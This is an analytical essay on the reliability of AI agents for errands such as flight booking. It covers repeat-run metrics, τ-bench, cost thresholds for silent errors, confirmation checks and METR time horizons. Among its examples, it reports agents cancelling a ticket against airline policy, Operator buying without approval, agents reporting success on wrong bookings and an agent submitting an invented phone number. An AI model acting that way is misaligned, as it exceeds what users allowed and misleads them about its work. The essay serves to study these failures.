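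pass^4 is easy to misread as the chance that four different trips all go well. If a traveller picks four trips at random from a long list, that chance is 6.25% with either agent. The steady agent is better for someone who repeats the same trip, or who has learned which airlines it can handle.

Raising an agent's success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average when the rate comes from a small number of runs. If an agent completes a task in four of five runs, raising 80% to the fourth power gives 41% for pass^4. The estimate should be 20%, because only one of the five possible groups of four runs consists entirely of successes.

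### τ-bench and its successors

The measure comes from τ-bench, a test launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The model being tested acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, and another model plays the customer. The agent looks up flights, changes bookings and issues refunds through direct commands to a database, so it doesn't have to use a web page. Software then compares the final database with the correct one.

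GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, meaning the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was about 25%, a poor result for a shop that gets the same request every day. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and very weak on others.

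Single-run scores have since risen a lot. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which introduces a corrected version of the test, text agents that reason before acting reach about 85%. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a harder addition, in which agents use a library of 698 documents to handle banking requests. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of these tasks in a single run and 9.3% in all four runs. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

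The pass^4 score more than doubled while the single-run score rose by about half. This is weaker evidence of growing dependability than it seems, because a rise in the single-run score raises pass^4 by a larger proportion even if the agent is as erratic as before. Sierra had also changed how agents search the documents.

OpenRouter, a company that routes developers' requests to different models, has more recent airline results from its continuously run *τ²-Bench*. The best score on November 20, 2026, was 80.0%. For many models, OpenRouter also shows how much the average score varies between runs, but it doesn't report pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. One of its examples shows why pass^k is needed. A customer asked to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-4o mini cancelled it and promised a $208 refund in one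 run, but correctly refused in another.

Pass^k also has a weakness on these refusal tasks. An agent that turned away every customer would pass them every time, because the software only checks that the database hasn't changed.

### The same screen, a different result

The results of agents that work from screens also vary from run to run. Guan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini attempt 278 of their short page-control tasks twice, using only screenshots. It scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, about 24 from success to failure and as many the other way. About 44% of the tasks therefore succeeded in both runs, and 61% succeeded in at least one.

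*GUI-HARVEST* (2026) ran 361 desktop tasks three times per model. Between 11.8% and 20.4% of the tasks scored zero in one run and earned some credit in another. The researchers reset the computer before each run, but clocks, notifications and loading times still differed. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite results. On an airline's site, a seat map that loads a second late could also change the outcome.

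Some of the variation comes from ambiguous requests. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, traced inconsistent results to chance events during the run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's approach. They recommend letting agents ask about anything unclear. For the Los Angeles booking, asking whether Newark is acceptable could keep an agent from choosing JFK one day and Newark the next when given the same request.

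### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated runs show whether an agent fails, but not whether it could have warned the user or how much damage it did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | A failure in the Los Angeles booking |
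|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs | The same request produces the right ticket once and the wrong one the next time |
| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | "March 12" works, but "the second Friday in March" doesn't |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | The agent is equally confident about right and wrong tickets |
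| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | The agent pays without asking |

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15. The researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

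The researchers found that reliability had improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy had risen a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Agents usually coped with technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on the airline tasks.

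Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* updates the results as new models are tested. As of late November 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to the tracker, the trend still holds, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. It has no results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so it can't show whether the finding applies to the current generation.

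The tracker also corrects a mistake in the measure of consistent outcomes. The original formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. The new one is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so four successes in five runs score 0.36. The February scores for consistent outcomes, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, were therefore too low. The corrected scores on the main leaderboard range from 0.55 to 0.87.

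Three of the tracker's pages show how the airline scores have changed: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
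| Overall reliability (average of the three above) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety, reported separately | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The improvement in reliability looks larger when measured against how much improvement was possible. The overall score rose by only 0.19, but it started at 0.70 and can't exceed 1. GPT-5.5 closed 63% of the gap to a perfect reliability score and 74% of the gap to perfect accuracy, so on these tasks reliability did not lag far behind accuracy.

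Most of that gain came from predictability, which depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more reliable just by completing more tasks. Consistency doesn't have this problem, and it rose by only 0.10. The finding is therefore most convincing for consistency, at least for models up to mid-2026.

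Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, provides a little evidence on newer models. Its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 57.8% of a set of office tasks in all five runs, compared with 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is progress, but Fable 5 still failed at least once on more than four tasks in ten.

### How many wrong tickets are too many

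*New Paper*, a summary of the study for general readers by three of its researchers (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan), suggests that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. Flight booking can tolerate more errors because a wrong ticket usually costs only money.

Suppose a correct booking saves the traveller $5 worth of time, and a wrong ticket costs $200. The errors that matter most are silent ones, where the agent buys the wrong ticket and reports success. If s is the share of runs that end in a correct booking and w is the share that end in a silent error, delegation pays when:

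5s − 200w > 0, or w/s < 1/40

The agent must make fewer than one silent error for every 40 correct bookings. If every run ends in a ticket, it must book correctly more than 97.6% of the time.

An agent exactly at this threshold is worth nothing to the traveller, because the losses from its occasional errors cancel the value of the time it saves. The average gain per booking is $2.95 at 99% reliability and $4.80 at 99.9%. Another tenfold reduction in errors would add less than 20 cents. The required reliability also depends on the trip. If a mistake in a family's holiday booking would cost $2,000 and the time saved is the same, the agent breaks even at one silent error per 400 correct bookings.

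The $200 loss can also vary. If the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours and the traveller notices the wrong date that evening, the mistake may take only a few minutes to fix. Someone else might also have to pay. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. That ruling concerned an airline's own chatbot, so a traveller who uses another company's agent can take little reassurance from it.

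Agents have not yet been tested on enough travel tasks to show that they meet even the basic threshold. An evaluator would need 122 bookings in a row without a silent error to be 95% confident that the silent error rate is below one in 41, and ClawBench has only 13 travel tasks.

### An agent that stops when unsure

An agent can fail fairly often and still be useful if it recognises its failures. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 bookings right, saving the traveller $5 of time on each, and buys the wrong ticket in the other 20, losing $200 on each. The traveller gains $400 of time but loses $4,000. If the agent instead stops and asks for help in 19 of the 20 bad cases, and each stop wastes $1 of the traveller's time, the traveller has a net gain of $181. If it stops in only 18, the traveller has a net loss of $18.

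In this example, the agent's success rate can now be 80% instead of nearly 98%, because detecting a bad booking is almost as good for the traveller as avoiding it. The limit on silent errors hardly changes, at about one per 42 correct bookings instead of one per 40.

Agents have difficulty stopping only when something is wrong. GPT-5.5 completed about 80% of the airline tasks on Princeton's tracker, and its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, an agent that stopped in 19 of 20 tasks it would have failed would also stop in about four-fifths of those it would have completed correctly. It would still make roughly one silent error for every 16 correct bookings, which is far too many.

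Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that agents often misunderstand a company's rules, give the same wrong answer when they try again, and report success anyway. These failures would be even harder to catch, because an agent can be consistent and still buy a fare without the bag every time. Toloka also finds that when agents make mistakes, they tend to do too little. In a booking, that could leave the traveller without a ticket, which is less harmful than having the wrong one if the traveller finds out in time.

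### Asking the user to confirm

The user can also check the order before the agent pays. Suppose the traveller's time is worth $30 an hour, so that the $5 saving is ten minutes and a two-minute check costs $1. If the check costs c and catches a share d of the wrong orders, delegation pays when:

5s − 200(1 − d)w − c > 0

| Check before payment | Correct bookings needed per wrong order | Success rate needed |
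|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 97.6% |
| Two minutes, catches half the errors | 25 | 96.2% |
| Six minutes, catches nine in ten | 11.5 | 92% |
| Two minutes, catches nine in ten | 5.25 | 84% |

These figures assume that every run reaches the payment page. A careful check of the order makes a mediocre agent usable, but a careless check barely helps. If the check takes the user ten minutes, even a perfect agent saves no time.

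As agents improve, checking their orders becomes less worthwhile. A two-minute check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile on average only if at least one order in 180 is wrong. With a better agent, a traveller who cares only about the average outcome would do better to skip the check.

It isn't clear that people catch close to nine errors in ten. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The display was tested on question-answering, where mistakes may be harder to see than a wrong date on an order page.

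People supervising an agent can also focus on the wrong part of the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative web pages, such as those designed to push customers into unwanted purchases. Supervisors remained vulnerable to these designs, and supervision sometimes narrowed their attention so much that they missed other things. For example, a traveller checking the date might overlook travel insurance that the site added to the order.

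Frequent requests for approval make people less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that had access to users' files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do, and some reports had both problems.

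A booking agent can avoid much of this by asking once, at payment, and showing the whole order next to the original request. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instead describes an agent instructed to get human approval before making a purchase, submitting a form or typing sensitive information. If it followed these instructions literally, the traveller would have to approve the flight search, the passenger details and the payment, and might be clicking "yes" automatically by the last one.

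*When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers a way to calculate when an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task. The calculation accounts only for time, and the paper notes that it leaves out the fee for changing a wrong flight. Adding a $200 loss would make the check before payment far more valuable than any earlier one. The paper also warns that advertising an agent's high test scores can lead users to trust it too much and stop checking.

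A confirmation step works only if the agent waits for the user to respond. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's approval. A harness that blocks the final request until the user clicks a button would be safer than an instruction to wait, which the model can fail to follow.

### How often people get it wrong

People book wrong dates too, and a fair comparison has to count their mistakes. If a traveller booking alone would buy a wrong ticket with probability h, the agent only has to avoid making things much worse. Without a check before payment, delegation pays when the agent's rate of wrong tickets is below:

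(5 + 200h)/205

If people never made mistakes, an agent could get up to 2.4% of bookings wrong and still be worth using. If people bought the wrong ticket once in 100 bookings, that limit would be 3.4%, and at twice in 100 it would be 4.4%, nearly double the 2.4% limit.

No one seems to have published measurements of how often people book the wrong flight. The 100% human success rate on ClawBench doesn't measure this, because the human runs served as the answer key. If a participant had ordered the wrong item, the judge would have marked agents down for ordering the right one. Human reviewers in the study by Rosset and colleagues overlooked details, but grading an agent's work is a different task from buying one's own ticket.

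Researchers could measure the human error rate by giving people and agents the same requests on a copy of an airline's site and applying the same checks to both. If people make one mistake per 100 bookings, a study with 299 bookings would have a 95% chance of observing at least one mistake. Participants would take about 22 hours in total at the median pace of the people who did ClawBench's tasks.

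## Whether progress elsewhere predicts progress on errands

AI agents can now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update. This task length, called the time horizon, was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. People finished ClawBench's errands in a median of 266 seconds, yet the best agent in the original test failed two-thirds of them. If difficulty depended only on length, an agent with a time horizon of more than a day would almost never fail a task that takes a person under five minutes.

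### How METR fits a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the formula:

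P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. METR's average β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed at METR's tasks, they usually finish several times faster than people. On ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 took more than twice as long as people, an early hint that errands are a different kind of work from METR's tasks.

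The best agent in ClawBench's original test was also much older than the models with 27-hour horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 allows a fairer comparison because researchers have tested it on both kinds of task. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. With an average β, the curve implies a 99% chance that it completes a task that takes a person 266 seconds. It passed 61.4% of ClawBench tasks in Hermes, the better of the two harnesses.

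If every errand took 266 seconds, a 61.4% success rate would imply a horizon of about eight minutes, roughly one-hundredth of the 12-hour horizon for software. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the software horizon could be about 40 to 500 times as long as the one for errands.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the figures for how long tasks take people. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while changing the doubling time by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons is far too small to explain the gap.

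### Why length is a poor guide to errands

People finish errands quickly because they take in a page at a glance and already know how calendars and checkouts work. A person can pass a bot check in a few seconds, but the same check may prevent an agent from finishing the task.

Task length is an imperfect predictor of success even on METR's own tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The median ClawBench errand falls within this range, where knowing whether a task takes five minutes or twenty does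 little to help predict whether an agent can do it.

The link is even weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3% of the tasks that would take a skilled user more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that would take under 30 minutes. The paper attributes this to the demands of reading and interacting with the screen, and concludes that trends in time horizons on software tasks apply only partly to computer use.

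Some of the gap may also come from how familiar the people being timed were with the tasks. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted, not what the maintainers' times predicted. Most adults have booked a flight before, so ClawBench's human times may be more like the maintainers'. If newcomers to online shopping needed 5 to 18 times as long, Opus 4.6's horizon on errands would rise from eight minutes to between 38 minutes and about two and a quarter hours, which would narrow the gap a lot but not close it.

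METR also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. An airline's site would probably rate as messy. But agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others, so messiness may make agents worse at errands than at software without slowing their progress on errands.

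### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same kind of curve to existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on WebArena's copied websites and on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, where they were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

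These estimates are rough because METR assumed a β of 0.6 where it had only an overall score for a benchmark, and took the lengths of the OSWorld tasks from recorded demonstrations. METR suggested poor tools as one reason for the short horizons, since the OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That explanation fits WebArena less well, because agents there could work from the page's code.

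A time horizon means little if longer tasks aren't harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison. ClawBench may have the same problem. People finished 90% of its errands in under 445 seconds, which is too narrow a range to tell whether longer errands are harder for agents. Opus 4.6's eight-minute horizon is therefore just its success rate in another form, and bot checks lower it as much as poor skills do.

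In 2025, METR didn't know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Scores on OSWorld have since risen quickly. The research group Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks, in a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which covers a newer version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2%.

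Progress on OSWorld is good evidence that agents have become better at using a computer, but weaker evidence that they have become better at using airline sites. Epoch AI notes that agents can do much of OSWorld with typed commands and short Python programs, but a traveller's agent can't run a program on an airline's server to book a seat.

If errands are still 40 to 100 times behind software, a software horizon of 27 hours would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on errands, and the curve would predict that the best current agents complete 75% to 87% of tasks as long as ClawBench's. Running the newest models on ClawBench would test this prediction. The curve is a poor guide to success rates close to 100%. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

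Benchmarks may overstate progress in software too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These ratios are approximate because Naam's projections start from a general index of AI ability instead of METR's direct measurements.

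Progress is probably uneven partly because developers can train models most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that this acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A program can easily check a flight booking on a copy of an airline's site, so developers could let an agent practise there millions of times, but this would help only if the skill carried over to real airlines' sites.

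### The exchange between Cotra and Narayanan

Cotra and Narayanan debated this question in April 2025, with travel booking as one of their examples. Narayanan thinks the outside world puts a "speed limit" on AI development. In his view, agents can learn to handle unusual cases without a programmer writing a rule for each one, but they will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and few people want to be the test subjects. Wrong bookings on a real site cost travellers money, unlike those on a copy of the site.

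Cotra suspects that agents lack one or two specific abilities, namely noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from a small number of examples. If these abilities reached human level, agents might become reliable without learning from a huge number of real bookings. Companies could develop the abilities through games, code and simulations. As an illustration, Cotra suggests that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. A booking agent with both abilities would notice the wrong date, March 13, on the order page and go back to change it, even on a site it had never used.

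Cotra's account fits mistakes such as a wrong date or a forgotten bag, which the agent has enough information to find by comparing the screen with the request. Narayanan's fits problems that a copied site is unlikely to reproduce, such as a bank's response to an unusual payment. Bans like United's could slow the learning he considers necessary, because developers can't collect experience from bookings that an airline forbids.

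Narayanan agreed that several results would change his mind or count strongly against his position, most of them proposed by Cotra.

| Result | Narayanan's response in 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant that books flights and works well without special setup, by 2026 | "a big shift" | No published test shows one |
| An agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, but too slow and expensive to sell | "super convincing" | Extra computing raises scores, but not to reliable levels |
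| A real-world skill that an AI develops mostly in a lab | The most convincing kind of experiment | Hard to judge without knowing the training data |
| AI companies letting AI make decisions in many areas, including purchasing | Would substantially change his views | Signs of faster AI research, but little about purchasing |

Cotra was less specific. She said they could help distinguish their views by looking at how well training on easily collected data transfers to messier tasks, such as booking flights. But she didn't name a result that would make her abandon her own view.

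The first result in the table is the most relevant to a traveller, and by late 2026 Narayanan had no reason to change his mind about it. Comet's Southwest purchase shows that an agent can sometimes buy a ticket, which is well short of doing so reliably. Nobody has published a test of the newest models on live checkouts, though, so the evidence doesn't rule out that one of them is close to reliable.

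Narayanan said in 2025 that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could make agents reliable. GPT-6 Sol failed more than half of the tasks on EverydayBench even at its highest effort setting, which is consistent with his observation.

The high scores on OSWorld and office software would support Cotra if the models had learned those skills from quite different tasks, but they would be weaker evidence if developers had trained the models on similar exercises. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, and Cotra said that this makes good tests of transfer hard to build.

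METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their skill at programming evidently hasn't carried over evenly to other tasks. But designing an evaluation is far more open-ended than checking a date, so these results don't show that booking will also lag.

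Agents have made some progress on noticing errors. Later models repeat failed actions much less often than GPT-4 did. However, in METR's 2025 comparison, OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in 16 of 32 failed runs, compared with 8 of 31 for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, which may explain part of the increase. A year later, GPT-5.5 was still only moderately able to tell its successes from its failures on simulated airline tasks. Agents have improved at the ability Cotra considers most important, but not yet enough to make bookings dependable.

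Even software horizons are hard to predict, and forecasts for errands have even less data behind them. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out in February, she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

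### Open-world evaluations

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Kapoor, Kirgis, Narayanan and colleagues, proposes a way to get evidence that neither software horizons nor ordinary benchmarks provide. It recommends giving an agent one or a few real-world tasks that would typically take a person days or weeks, then studying the record of what the agent did. People may step in when something incidental stops the agent, as long as they document the help. Cotra took part in conversations that informed the project.

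The argument for such tests is that benchmarks can either overstate or understate ability. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and some platforms are used for both. They also leave out much of the disorder of real tasks. Benchmarks can understate ability when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could have done everything else, or when a budget spread over hundreds of tasks leaves too little for each. ClawBench uses live sites, which avoids some of the overstatement but makes understatement more likely.

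Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on an errand that has little to do with shopping but includes many of the same obstacles. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw (the harness from ClawBench's original test), to get a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store. It had to write the app and a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms, and submit everything for review. The researchers first did two practice runs to find faults in their setup, and told the agent that this was a test and that it could ask for help with CAPTCHAs.

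The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The work up to submission cost about $25, but checking the app's status every five minutes brought the total to about $1,000.

People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the test setup, such as a harness crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, the same mistake that an agent made on the Make-A-Wish site in ClawBench. Apple accepted the app anyway, so a simple pass-or-fail result would have hidden the mistake, which the researchers discovered only when they reviewed the record.

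The researchers also survey ten earlier experiments. The closest to consumer errands is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, buying and selling goods. The first version lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A later version with newer models made a profit each week, according to Anthropic, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away. The improvement after real use fits Narayanan's view, but the newer models alone could also explain it.

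An open-world test of flight booking could give the agent a real payment card and ask it to arrange a family's trip, including a later change of date and a refund. A person could handle one-time codes and bot checks. The test would let the final request through, so unlike ClawBench, it could cover what happens after payment. A few hundred dollars for tickets would be a modest addition to the budget of the App Store experiment.

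Such a test couldn't measure how often agents succeed. The App Store agent succeeded in one run, which rules out only success rates below 5% at 95% confidence. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or a few runs can't show which of two agents is better, because chance may matter more than any difference between them. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, since the websites will have changed and an agent may find advice online that wasn't there before. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of a success is due to the agent. Records of long runs can be too large to read in full, and the researchers think they may have missed other errors in the records of their own run. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.
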